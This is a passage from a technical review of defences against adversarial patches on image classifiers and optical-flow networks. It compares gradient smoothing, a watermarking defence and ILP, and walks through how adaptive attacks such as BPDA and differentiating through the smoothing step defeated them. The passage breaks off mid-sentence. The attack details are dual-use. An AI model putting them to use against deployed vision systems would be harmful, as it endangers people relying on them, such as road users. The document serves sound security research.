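Because the threshold applies to a block's mean, the defence ignores isolated edges. A block has 225 pixels, and its g values must add up to more than 22.5 to trigger the defence. A single line of 15 pixels with a g of 1, such as the edge of a roof crossing the block, adds up to only 15, so it stays unchanged. Two such lines add up to 30, and the defence blackens both. Fur, foliage and lettering can therefore trigger the defence, because they have many edges close together.

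Because of the rescaling, the treatment of each pixel also depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose the raw gradients in a photograph run from 0 to 0.5. A pixel with a raw gradient of 0.15 then has a g of 0.3. If someone pastes in a patch with a raw gradient of 1.0 at its sharpest point, the same pixel's g falls to 0.15, and a block whose mean was 0.18 now has a mean of 0.09 and is no longer darkened. The defence therefore concentrates the darkening on a harsh patch and darkens the natural texture around it less. This may be one reason the defended classifier did almost as well on patched images as on clean ones.

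### Results against attackers who ignored the defence

Naseer and colleagues tested gradient smoothing in the same set-up as the watermarking defence, with Inception v3 and LaVAN patches along the image borders. For comparison, they also tested several general-purpose filters that other researchers had proposed against faint noise. The attacker had up to 1,000 steps to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label.

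They also tried the larger Adversarial Patch, at 95 by 95 pixels or about 10 per cent of the image. A patch of this size would have covered the main object in many photographs, so they prepared 1,000 images that the classifier labelled "toaster" with at least 90 per cent confidence. The last column of the table gives the share of these images that the classifier labelled correctly after each defence. This is in effect a repair rate, so it can exceed the clean accuracy in the first column.

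| Defence | No patch | LaVAN, 42×42 | LaVAN, 52×52 | LaVAN, 60×60 | Adversarial Patch, 95×95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% | 0% |
| Gradient smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% | 90.5% |
| Median filter, 3×3 window | 70.59% | 63.90% | 62.15% | 59.81% | 49.1% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 33.72% | 22.04% | 45% |
| Total variation minimisation, weight 10 | 70.21% | 14.48% | 4.64% | 1.73% | 1% |
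| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 72.83% | 13.40% | 3.89% | 1.25% | 0% |

Naseer and colleagues chose the settings in the table so that all the defences had roughly the same clean accuracy, which makes the comparison fair. Gradient smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.56 percentage points. With smoothing, the classifier was about 70 per cent accurate at every patch size, whereas the largest patch cut its accuracy to less than 1 per cent when it had no defence.

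Gradient smoothing also lowered accuracy on clean images far less than the watermarking defence, which reduced the same classifier's accuracy by 22.8 points. The break-even calculation from the previous section shows that, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, gradient smoothing raises overall accuracy once about 7 per cent of images carry a patch, compared with 29 per cent for the watermarking defence.

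JPEG compression also discards high-frequency detail, but it mainly removes detail that is faint. It converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. A patch may use the full range of brightness, so its fine patterns can be strong enough to survive the rounding. At quality 10, the harshest setting Naseer and colleagues tried, accuracy against the smallest patch reached 53.10 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 60.25 per cent.

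Total variation minimisation replaces an image with a similar one that varies less between neighbouring pixels, and bit-depth reduction limits the number of brightness levels. Both were designed to counter small changes and did little against large ones.

The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, was the best of the general-purpose filters. It raised accuracy against the smallest patches from 11.00 to 63.90 per cent without locating them, so a large part of the recovery in these tests required only disturbing the patch. LaVAN patches fitted to one image and one position are fragile, and Karmon and colleagues had already found that moving one by a single pixel could make it fail.

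The toaster patches are a harder test because their makers trained them to survive changes of position, size and angle. Gradient smoothing, which locates the patch and blackens it, clearly worked better here than the mild filtering of the median filter, repairing nine in ten images compared with about half.

### Choosing the smoothing factor

A larger λ removes more of both the patch and the scene. At λ = 1.5, a pixel in a selected block turns black when its g is above 0.667. The threshold falls to 0.435 at λ = 2.3 and 0.286 at λ = 3.5.

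*Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (Cheng and Wang, 2022) retested the defence on two classifiers with 5,000 images each. It used one LaVAN patch for all images instead of fitting one to each, and always placed it near the top right corner. It also enlarged the images to 400 by 400 pixels, so the same patch sizes covered only 1 to 2 per cent of the area. The table compares its results for VGG16, an older and simpler network, with those of Naseer and colleagues for Inception v3.

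| Test | λ | No patch | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues, Inception v3 | 1.5 | 72.72% | 67.68% | 64.13% | 55.67% |
| | 1.9 | 71.84% | 70.40% | 68.84% | 66.98% |
| | 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |
| Cheng and Wang, VGG16 | 2.3 | 68.64% | 55.60% | 36.48% | 20.74% |
| | 2.7 | 67.74% | 60.92% | 50.70% | 37.98% |
| | 3.5 | 64.28% | 62.32% | 59.26% | 54.10% |

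On Inception v3, raising λ from 1.5 to 2.3 lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.67 points and raised accuracy against the largest patch by 13.7 points, which is clearly worthwhile for anyone who expects attacks. On VGG16, accuracy against the largest patch was only 20.74 per cent at the same λ. Raising λ to 3.5 brought this to 54.10 per cent but lowered clean accuracy to 64.28 per cent, about 8 points below the undefended 72.24.

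The difference comes partly from the classifier. Cheng and Wang also tested Inception v3, where gradient smoothing with λ = 2.3 kept accuracy at 76.98 per cent against the largest patch and 77.66 per cent on clean images. They had raised the block threshold γ to 0.2 for both classifiers, which leaves more of each image untouched, but what remained of the patch affected Inception v3 less than VGG16. The defence doesn't take the classifier into account, so a λ tuned for one network can be quite wrong for another.

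Cheng and Wang reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images by combining the two ideas from 2018. Their variant darkens a pixel only if it lies in a high-contrast block and also scores highly in a saliency map. On VGG16 with λ = 3.5, this raised clean accuracy from 64.28 to 68.20 per cent and accuracy against the smallest patch from 62.32 to 66.50 per cent. About half of the original loss on clean images had therefore come from unnecessary darkening. The variant needs an extra forward and backward pass through the classifier for each image.

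They looked through hundreds of failures of their own variants and concluded that most involved images the classifier had been unsure about or had already misclassified. Losing a little detail in such an image can be enough for another label to score higher than the right one.

### Patches with little sharp detail

All these figures depend on patches that happened to be noisy. Nothing in the optimisation behind LaVAN and Adversarial Patch discourages sharp contrast, and starting from random pixels introduces a lot of it. Cheng and Wang instead started from a natural picture that resembled the target class, in their example a baseball. The finished patch had much less high-frequency detail and also reached a lower loss, so the attacker lost nothing by making it smoother. They do not report how well gradient smoothing worked against these patches.

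*Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) offers more direct evidence. It describes a detector that, like gradient smoothing, looks for high-frequency content, but flags images instead of repairing them. The detector isolates this content with wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail. Attackers who optimised patches to evade it needed a larger distortion, but they succeeded, and the patches that got through had smoother textures and colour gradients.

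An attacker can also take an ordinary sticker and search only for the most damaging place to put it, without optimising its pixels. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, tested gradient smoothing against this attack and others on photographs of traffic signs, with every patch covering 5 per cent of the image. Gradient smoothing raised the accuracy of VGG19 from 22.80 to 68.29 per cent against LaVAN, but only from 35.87 to 36.97 per cent against the stickers.

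The signs were still recognisable with the stickers on them, since a defence that Chen and Wei had trained on such images reached 78.25 per cent accuracy. Gradient smoothing worked better with another classifier, ResNet-50, raising accuracy against the stickers from 29.50 to 52.25 per cent. Accuracy on LaVAN images again recovered much further, to 85.25 per cent. Chen and Wei object that gradient smoothing picks up edges all over the picture and cannot distinguish those that belong to a patch.

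The first assumption is therefore true of patches made in a particular way, and an attacker who has read about the defence can make them differently. Naseer and colleagues tried to find out, using an adaptive attack, whether such an attacker would also find a patch that beats the defence.

### The adaptive test of 2018

Few papers on patch defences had included an adaptive test at the time. Naseer and colleagues optimised LaVAN patches of 42 by 42 pixels against each defence in turn on 1,000 random ImageNet images, using BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for the defence. The target label, patch position and number of steps were the same for every defence.

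| Defence | Attack success rate with BPDA |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 83% |
| Total variation minimisation | 78.1% |
| Median filter | 75% |
| JPEG compression | 73.3% |
| Watermarking defence | 25.6% |
| Gradient smoothing | 18% |

The attack worked against the general-purpose filters. The median filter had seemed reasonably effective against attacks that ignored it, but three in four patches now got past it. Gradient smoothing held the attacker's success rate to 18 per cent, and Naseer and colleagues called it by far the most resistant of the defences they had tested.

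Naseer and colleagues contradict themselves about the watermarking defence. In the body of the paper, they write that they gave it the location of the patch, but their caption to the results describes the blind version. The reported success rate fits the caption better. The non-blind version discards the attacker's pixels, so a patch could reach its target only if the classifier happened to give the repainted image that label. With a thousand possible labels, this would hardly happen in a quarter of cases. If "success" meant any wrong label, the classifier's ordinary mistakes could explain a rate that high, but the 18 per cent for gradient smoothing would then be lower than the classifier's usual error rate on clean images.

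Naseer and colleagues attribute the result to the small space that the attacker can search. BPDA was developed for attacks that can alter every pixel. An Inception v3 input image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values across three colour channels, and a patch of 42 by 42 pixels contains only 5,292 of them. They argue that gradient smoothing shrinks this space further by pushing high-frequency noise inside the patch almost to zero, which leaves little gradient activity there for BPDA to exploit.

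Every defence in the test faced a patch of the same size, so the patch's small size cannot explain the gap between the defences. The explanation has to be the second step, the suppression of noise, which limits only some patches. Under the defence's formula, a patch reaches the classifier unchanged if all its blocks have a mean g of 0.1 or less, and pixels with a g below 0.435 partly survive even in a selected block. An attacker can therefore still use some patterns, mostly smoother ones. The attack success rate of 18 per cent could mean that few harmful patches exist among these patterns, or that the search did not find them.

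Naseer and colleagues expected the protection to weaken as the patch grew, as they said it would for any defence, and they granted that an attacker with unlimited freedom to change an image can get past every defence. They reported adaptive results only for the 42 by 42 patch, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly the protection weakens as the patch grows. For critical systems, they recommended using a detector, then a transformation such as gradient smoothing, and then an adversarially trained classifier.

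### Later tests with a similar outcome

Two later groups also designed attacks that took gradient smoothing into account, and failed to break it. Chen and Wei combined BPDA with both kinds of patch on ResNet-50, again with traffic signs and patches covering 5 per cent of the image. Accuracy with gradient smoothing was 77.37 per cent against Adversarial Patch and 68.50 per cent against LaVAN, down from about 83 and 85 per cent when the attacker ignored the defence. Accuracy with the watermarking defence fell to 5.00 and 15.00 per cent, hardly better than with no defence.

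Chen and Wei agree with Naseer and colleagues about gradient smoothing but get a very different result for the watermarking defence, although both groups call their attack BPDA. The classifier, the images and the patch size all differed. BPDA also lets the attacker choose the stand-in, and Chen and Wei do not specify theirs when they describe the test, so the two attacks may not have been equally strong.

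Cheng and Wang included the defence in the LaVAN objective and trained a new patch for use on many images, but the attack produced no effective patch. They suggest that the area the defence darkens depends on the image and the patch's position, so the attacker has no single pattern to learn. This variation would not protect against an attacker who fits a patch to one image and one position, as in the test by Naseer and colleagues.

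Their optimisation also produced an odd result, a patch with every pixel set to zero. A search that has stopped making progress towards its target leaves a plain black square like this, which is weak evidence about the patches the search never reached.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the favourable verdict of 2018, crediting gradient smoothing with the highest resistance to BPDA. Chiang and colleagues had broken the defence five years earlier by computing loss gradients through the smoothing step instead of ignoring it.

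## The 2020 attacks that broke both defences

Neither of the 2018 papers had shown that a small, solid patch could defeat its defence. Hayes's bypass scattered pixels over a wide area, and Naseer and colleagues' adaptive attack on gradient smoothing succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. At ICLR in 2020, Chiang and colleagues showed that small, solid patches could defeat both defences. Their paper is mainly about a new defence that comes with a proof, which they wanted because they had broken the older defences so easily.

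### The test on ImageNet

Chiang and colleagues kept close to the original conditions, using the same two classifiers, VGG-19 and Inception v3, and the three patch sizes from the gradient smoothing paper. The attacker could give the patch any valid pixel values and succeeded if the classifier output any wrong label. They restricted the patch to a corner of the image, which favoured the defences because a patch there seldom touches the main object. They optimised the patch with IFGSM, one of the simplest iterative attacks.

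They ran IFGSM twice against each defence, once ignoring the defence when computing loss gradients and once taking it into account. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Attacker | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Takes it into account | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking defence | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
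| Watermarking defence | Takes it into account | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The figures for the attacker who ignored the defence help check whether Chiang and colleagues reproduced the defences faithfully. Figures far below those in the original papers might have pointed to poor copies. They report that they could mostly reproduce the original results, and their figures for gradient smoothing are slightly better than the originals.

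Once the attacker took the defence into account, accuracy fell by 64 to 70 points with gradient smoothing and by 40 to 43 points with the watermarking defence. The table has no row for an undefended classifier, but Naseer and colleagues had found that an undefended Inception v3 was 11.00, 2.79 and 0.78 per cent accurate against LaVAN patches of the same three sizes. The comparison is rough, because LaVAN aims for one particular wrong label, but it suggests that gradient smoothing left the classifier only two or three points more accurate than it would have been with no defence.

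The result for the watermarking defence also refutes the claim by Hayes that a small confined patch cannot get past it.

### Why the identity works against the watermarking defence

Chiang and colleagues broke the watermarking defence with BPDA, replacing the defence with the identity function on the backward pass. They don't explain why this works where Hayes's direct attack had stalled, but the defence's formula suggests a reason.

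The classifier receives x'' = x' ⊙ (1 − c), where c is 1 over the suspected patch and 0 elsewhere. For a given mask, this turns pixels inside the suspected patch black and leaves the rest unchanged. The identity is therefore exact for pixels outside the suspected patch and wrong for those inside it.

For the masked pixels, an incorrect derivative is more useful to the attacker than the true one. The true derivative is zero, because changing those pixels doesn't change the black square in the output. An attacker who follows the true derivative therefore stops improving the patch as soon as the defence finds it, which is what happened to the attack that Hayes tried.

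With the identity, the attacker runs the classifier on the picture with the black square in it and calculates how the loss would change if each black pixel were brighter. Suppose the loss would rise by 3 per unit of brightness at one pixel. If the attacker's own pixel there has a brightness of 0.400, IFGSM raises it one level, to about 0.404. The mask still hides this pixel, so the classifier's output doesn't change. But the defence computes its saliency map from the picture before masking, so every hidden step alters the map a little. If the cluster thins out or breaks into regions smaller than the threshold φ, the defence stops masking that area and the classifier receives the pattern the attacker has built there.

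This procedure does not directly steer the patch towards a sparse saliency map. The attacker reaches one by repeatedly changing the patch and checking how the defence responds, which leaves room for a better attack. For example, the penalty that Subramanya and colleagues had used to hide patches from Grad-CAM could be adapted to the map in this defence. Chiang and colleagues did not need such a penalty. Their attacker also had the easier goal of causing any wrong label, and Hayes had already found that patches with this goal give the defence a weaker signal to detect.

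### Differentiating through the smoothing step

To attack gradient smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step itself in the backward pass instead of using a stand-in. They acknowledge that dividing the image into blocks and applying a threshold are not differentiable, but say that the smoothing operation still provides enough gradient information. The paper does not give the derivative, so the analysis below uses one worked out from the defence's formula.

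Take a pixel i in a block that the defence has selected. If λg is below 1, the defence outputs

T_i = x_i · (1 − λg_i)

Brightening the pixel changes both factors, because g measures the contrast between the pixel and its neighbours. By the product rule,

∂T_i/∂x_i = (1 − λg_i) − λx_i · ∂g_i/∂x_i

The term (1 − λg) is the fraction of any change in brightness that remains after the darkening. The other term, −λx · ∂g/∂x, accounts for the change in the darkening. If brightening the pixel makes it stand out more, the defence darkens it more.

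The identity replaces the whole expression with 1. How bad an approximation this is depends on what the defence does to the pixel.

| Treatment of the pixel | Output T | True derivative | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its block is not selected | x | 1 | 1 |
| Selected, λg below 1 | x(1 − λg) | (1 − λg) − λx · ∂g/∂x | 1 |
| Selected, λg above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A simplified example shows how much the two can differ. It uses only the horizontal gradient g, the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and assumes that the sharpest edge in the picture has a raw gradient of 1. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.80 and its neighbour 0.50, g is 0.30. With λ = 2.3, the defence outputs 0.80 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.248. The true derivative is 0.31 − 2.3 × 0.80 × 1 = −1.53, so brightening this pixel makes the output darker.

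Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to receive a brighter pixel here. Using the identity as the derivative, the attacker raises the pixel to 0.81, but the contrast grows to 0.31 and the output drops to 0.232. Using the true derivative, the attacker lowers the pixel to 0.79, and the output rises to 0.263. The true derivative also accounts for the neighbour, since raising it reduces the contrast too. If the attacker raises the neighbour to 0.51 in the same step, the output reaches 0.281.

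IFGSM uses only the sign of the loss gradient. The factor (1 − λg) is positive wherever clipping has not set in, so dropping it alone would not change the direction of each step in this example. Dropping −λx · ∂g/∂x, however, can reverse the sign. In the simplified setting, this happens for every pixel that is brighter than its neighbour and whose x and g add up to more than about 0.435. For a pixel darker than its neighbour, brightening reduces the contrast, so both terms are positive and the identity gives the correct sign. An attacker using the identity therefore steps in the wrong direction on the bright spikes in a noisy patch, and making them sharper only causes the defence to darken them further.

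The true derivative accounts for both the defence and the classifier, and following it makes the patch smoother in many places, but not everywhere. Where the attacker wants the classifier to receive a darker pixel, following the derivative increases contrast so that the defence darkens the pixel.

The attacker can also exploit the rescaling of g, because a single very sharp point lowers g everywhere else in the picture. Suppose the sharpest edge in a photograph has a raw gradient of 0.5, and the raw gradients in one block of the patch average 0.07. The mean g in that block is 0.14, above the threshold of 0.1, so the defence darkens the block. If the attacker adds one isolated point with a raw gradient of 1.0, the other values halve, to a mean of 0.07. The few pixels around the sharp point raise the mean by about 0.02, so the block stays below the threshold and the defence leaves it unchanged.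 An attacker who differentiates through the rescaling can discover this, although Chiang and colleagues do not say whether their attack did.

Clipping is a greater obstacle to the attack. When λg exceeds 1, the pixel is clipped to black and stays black under small changes. If this happens across a whole patch, the true derivative is zero everywhere and cannot guide the attack. Scheurer and colleagues, who later attacked the same defence in motion-estimation systems, found that clipping caused most of the lost gradient. They added a penalty on the patch's image gradients so that the attack could continue to adjust black areas.

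Chiang and colleagues do not describe how they dealt with clipping, but the low accuracies they report show that it did not stop their attack. The formula allows two explanations. A patch that starts out flat or nearly flat lies in unselected blocks, where the identity matches the true derivative, and the defence begins to alter it only as its contrast increases. In a noisy patch, some pixels will usually have a g low enough to escape clipping, and their outputs still depend on their neighbours, including those that have turned black. These pixels can give the attack enough information to lower the contrast around them.

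Changing λ has no effect on a patch whose blocks all stay below the threshold γ. A larger λ only blackens more pixels in the blocks above the threshold, which makes the attacker's search for a working patch harder. Lowering γ would allow fewer patches to stay below the threshold, but it would also darken more of the ordinary texture in every clean image.

### Why the 2018 test missed these patches

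The adaptive test by Naseer and colleagues used the identity as its stand-in, which assumes that T(x) ≈ x. This is reasonable for JPEG compression, a median filter, and gradient smoothing over most of a picture. It fails inside a noisy patch, where gradient smoothing turns bright pixels black, because those are the pixels that the attacker is adjusting.

Athalye and colleagues had noted that computing gradients through a smooth, differentiable preprocessing step is often enough to defeat it. Gradient smoothing is differentiable apart from the block selection and the clipping, so this simpler method was available in 2018. BPDA can help even with a differentiable system if its stand-in gives a more useful gradient than the real function. However, using the identity function as the stand-in gives a less useful gradient for pixels that the defence has darkened but not blackened.

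This suggests another explanation for the 18 per cent success rate. The lack of gradient activity in the patch may only have hindered the search, although Naseer and colleagues took it as evidence of a strong defence. The later attack used patches of the same size and left only 14 per cent of images correctly labelled, so harmful patches were plentiful and the earlier search had failed to find them.

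It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the derivative, because the two tests also differed in other ways. Naseer and colleagues required a particular wrong label, chosen at random, while Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label. The results for the watermarking defence suggest that such differences matter. Both groups used the identity for the backward pass when attacking it, so the derivative cannot explain why the attack succeeded 25.6 per cent of the time in one test but left only 13 per cent accuracy in the other. The easier goal and the different classifier may account for some of that gap, and the 2018 paper is unclear about which version of the defence was tested. Similar differences probably explain part of the gap for gradient smoothing. Neither paper reports running both kinds of backward pass against gradient smoothing with everything else held constant,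 which would separate the causes.

Chen and Wei's later test provides some indirect evidence, because it used the same classifier, images and attack goal for both defences. The watermarking defence failed under BPDA, while gradient smoothing kept most of its accuracy. The analysis above predicts this pattern if the attacker uses the identity as the stand-in, which lets the attack progress against a mask but gives it wrong directions against smoothing. Chen and Wei do not name their stand-in, so the match is suggestive at best.

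*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) drew a similar lesson from different defences, warning against treating BPDA as a general-purpose way to optimise through any non-differentiable function. It examined thirteen defences whose papers had all included an adaptive test, and found improved attacks that got past every one. The identity test was still in use in 2024, when *DiffPAD*, which uses an image-generating model to clean up patches, ran its adaptive attack on the assumption that the defence's output equals the clean input.

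### Smaller images, and results that complicate the story

Chiang and colleagues also tested the defences on two sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels). In these tests, the attacker could place the patch anywhere, including over the object. A 2 by 2 pixel patch covers about 0.5 per cent of an MNIST image, and a 5 by 5 patch covers about 2.4 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image. Each result comes from 400 random images and is averaged over three small networks.

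| Images and patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, defence ignored | Robust accuracy, defence taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | None | 98.4% | 80.1% | not applicable |
| MNIST, 2×2 | Gradient smoothing | 97.4% | 90.0% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | None | 66.3% | 25.4% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | Gradient smoothing | 64.9% | 31.3% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | Watermarking defence | 47.1% | 43.3% | 20.2% |
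| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | None | 66.5% | 0.4% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | Gradient smoothing | 51.2% | 22.11% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | Watermarking defence | 45.3% | 59.3% | 15.6% |

Gradient smoothing did worst against the larger patch on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 22.11 per cent when the attacker ignored the defence and 0.5 per cent when the attacker took it into account, about the same as the 0.4 per cent for undefended networks. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 15 points.

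On MNIST, the defence appears to have helped the attacker. The undefended networks labelled 80.1 per cent of attacked digits correctly, while the defended ones labelled only 60.7 per cent correctly once the attacker took the defence into account. The gap is unlikely to be chance, since the usual sampling error with 400 images is about two points.

Chiang and colleagues do not discuss this result, but the formula suggests how a preprocessing step could help the attacker. The attacker controls only four pixels, but with the defence in place, those pixels also affect how much the defence darkens the rest of the picture. If the patch pushes the mean of a block over the threshold, the defence darkens every sharp edge in the block, including the strokes of the digit. With the original block size of 15 by 15 pixels, one block would cover more than a quarter of an MNIST image.

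Another possibility is that the ordinary attack on the undefended networks was weak. The 80.1 per cent is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search might have brought it below 60. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that the defence protects against an informed attacker.

Against the larger patch on CIFAR-10, the watermarking defence kept 15.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.4 per cent without a defence. This might be real protection, because the defence masks whatever dominates the saliency map, and for some pictures there may be no pattern that both fools the network and avoids the mask.

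Some evidence suggests that the search fell short instead. When the patch grew from 4 pixels to 25, accuracy without a defence dropped from 25.4 to 0.4 per cent, but accuracy under the informed attack on the watermarking defence dropped only from 20.2 to 15.6 per cent. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when an attack is allowed to make much larger changes but does not succeed significantly more often. The comparison is imperfect because the defences' settings seem to have varied with patch size. With gradient smoothing, accuracy on clean images was 64.9 per cent in the small-patch tests and 51.2 per cent in the large-patch tests, although the patch itself cannot affect clean images. The average over three networks may also hide a large spread, since one network at 40 per cent and two near 3 per cent would average close to 15.6 per cent.

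The watermarking defence lowered clean accuracy on these images by about 21 points, and the informed attacker using the smaller patch pushed accuracy below that of the undefended networks.

Chiang and colleagues noticed that raising the watermarking defence's accuracy under the ordinary attack lowered its accuracy on clean images, sometimes below its accuracy on attacked ones. With the 5 by 5 patch, the defended networks correctly labelled 59.3 per cent of attacked images and 45.3 per cent of clean ones. Naseer and colleagues had found the same reversal on ImageNet. Both groups attribute it to the defence removing part of the object when there is no patch.

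### How much weight the figures can bear

Both defences depend heavily on their settings, and neither original paper offers a method for choosing them. Chiang and colleagues adjusted the settings for the small images by trial and error. This improved accuracy against the weaker, ordinary attack in only some cases, and they report only those cases. The table therefore has no watermarking results for MNIST and no gradient smoothing results for MNIST with a 5 by 5 patch.

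Poor settings probably do not explain why both defences collapsed on ImageNet, since their accuracy there was close to the published figures before the informed attack began. Better settings might have helped on the small images, which neither defence was designed for. However, the selection of cases already favours the defences, because it leaves out the settings in which they failed even against an attacker who ignored the defences.

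A smaller doubt is whether Chiang and colleagues tested the watermarking defence with the same saliency map as Hayes. They describe the map as using the gradient of the loss, whereas Hayes traced the score of the predicted label by guided backpropagation. A different map may have masked somewhat different regions. Any such difference was probably not large, because their result of 56 per cent for the smallest patch under the ordinary attack is only a little below the 63 per cent repair rate that Hayes reported for a patch of similar relative size.

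It is also unclear which images the ImageNet figures count. The paper defines robust accuracy as an average over all images, including those the classifier gets wrong without any attack. But it reports 78 per cent for gradient smoothing under the ordinary attack, which is higher than the 75.61 per cent that Naseer and colleagues measured for Inception v3 on clean images with no defence. A defended classifier under attack should not normally do better than the same classifier on clean images.

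One explanation is that Chiang and colleagues counted only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Another is that they used a more accurate copy of the network than the one Athalye and colleagues attacked, which reached 78.0 per cent on clean images. A small sample could also account for a few points.

Whether the figures cover all images or only those classified correctly at the start makes little difference to the main result. In the second case, the 14 per cent left by the informed attack would be about 11 per cent of all images (0.14 × 0.756) and the 78 per cent would be about 59, which is still a very large drop. The MNIST comparison would hardly change either, because the networks label over 97 per cent of clean digits correctly. The choice would matter more for the reversal on CIFAR-10. If the 59.3 per cent covered only images that the undefended networks got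 right, it would be about 39 per cent of all images, below the clean accuracy of 45.3, and the reversal would disappear. Naseer and colleagues observed a reversal on the full ImageNet validation set, so the evidence for the effect does not depend on this one figure.

All these attacks take iterative steps along the sign of a loss gradient. Using a single type of attack is enough to break a defence, since, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. But it is not enough to measure how much protection remains. Chiang and colleagues mention an attack by other researchers, in work unconnected with these two defences, that found 47 per cent more adversarial inputs than gradient-based search. The 15.6 per cent that the watermarking defence kept on CIFAR-10 could therefore fall further under a different method.

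In *PatchAttack*, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a software agent by trial and error to paste pieces of texture onto a picture. The agent used only the model's outputs as feedback, so the attack needs neither the model's weights nor a loss gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it made the classifier ResNet-50 produce the attacker's chosen wrong label 99.70 per cent of the time without a defence and 97.50 per cent of the time with gradient smoothing. The defence did make the attack more conspicuous, as the average area covered by the textures rose from 9.97 to 13.25 per cent of the image.

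These patches were several times larger than the squares in the other tests, and the attacker could place more than one, so the result is weak evidence of how well a single small patch would work. It does count against the objection that only an attacker with full access could defeat gradient smoothing, because the attack computes no gradients and obfuscating them therefore gives no protection. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 queries per image, which would be difficult for someone using a physical sticker but feasible against a copy of the system or an online service with no limit on use.

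## The same heuristic in motion estimation

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. A flow network takes two consecutive frames and returns the horizontal and vertical movement of every pixel. Robots use optical flow to navigate, and video software uses it to recognise what people are doing. The usual measure of accuracy is the endpoint error, the distance between the predicted and the true movement. If a pixel moved 3 pixels to the right and 4 down, and the network predicts no movement, the endpoint error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Researchers average this error over all pixels in the image.

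Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) introduced adversarial patches to motion estimation in *Attacking Optical Flow*. They pasted a round patch at the same place in both frames, as if stuck to the windscreen, so the true movement inside it was zero. They trained its pixels to reverse the predicted flow by minimising the cosine of the angle between the network's predictions with and without the patch. The cosine is 1 when the two predictions point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

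A patch can disrupt flow estimates far beyond the area it covers. In one scene, a patch covering 0.53 per cent of the image disturbed the flow estimated by the network FlowNetC in about half of the image. On KITTI, a collection of scenes filmed from a car, a patch covering 2.1 per cent raised FlowNetC's average error from 14.56 to 82.41 pixels. The error of SpyNet, which has a different design, rose only from 20.26 to 21.22. Ranjan and colleagues also showed that the attack works with a printed patch. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) argues, however, that digital attacks are often hard to transfer to physical scenes, because lighting, distance and viewing angle change what the camera records, and proposes an infrared attack instead.

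In 2020, the year Chiang and colleagues broke gradient smoothing for classifiers, Anand and colleagues brought it to motion estimation by placing it in front of a system that recognises actions from optical flow. They also proposed a related defence, inpainting with a Laplacian prior (ILP), which repaints suspicious areas instead of blackening them. Scheurer and colleagues point out that Anand and colleagues tested the defences only against patches made without knowledge of them, and did not measure how the defences affected the flow itself.

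### How ILP finds and repaints a patch

Gradient smoothing responds to the image gradient, whereas ILP responds to the second derivative of brightness, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. (The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions.) In a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, every step is 0.1, so the second derivative is zero. In a row of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the steps are +0.6 and −0.6, so the second derivative at the middle pixel is −1.2. ILP therefore does not respond to steady shading but responds strongly to noise and thin lines.

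ILP rescales the second derivatives and marks suspicious blocks in the same way as gradient smoothing. It then unmarks each pixel whose rescaled second derivative is low, so a flat spot inside a busy block stays unchanged. It repaints the remaining marked pixels with Telea's algorithm, which Hayes had used for patches in a known location.

Scheurer and colleagues chose the settings for both defences by testing them on FlowNetC. They used blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and a block threshold of 0.15. In ILP's second check, a pixel stays marked if its value exceeds about 0.033. For gradient smoothing, they set λ, the smoothing factor, to 15, far above the 2.3 that Naseer and colleagues used. A pixel in a marked block then turns black when its rescaled gradient exceeds 0.067, compared with 0.435 at λ = 2.3, so the defence blackens most of what it marks.

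### Building the adaptive attack

Scheurer and colleagues extended Chiang and colleagues' attack to optical flow and to ILP. Local gradient smoothing and ILP both contain steps that don't provide useful gradients, so the attack uses BPDA to bypass them.

| Step | Defence | Slope used in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting blocks | Both | 1 |
| Second check of marked pixels | ILP | 1 |
| Clipping the darkening | Gradient smoothing | 1 if the value lies between 0 and 1, otherwise 0 |
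| Repainting | ILP | 1 for pixels left alone, 0 for repainted pixels |

The zeros leave a gap. Where the defence has blackened or repainted a pixel, the loss gradient gives the attacker no direction for changing it. Chiang and colleagues had avoided this problem in their attack on the watermarking defence by using the identity for hidden pixels too. Scheurer and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that depends only on the patch:

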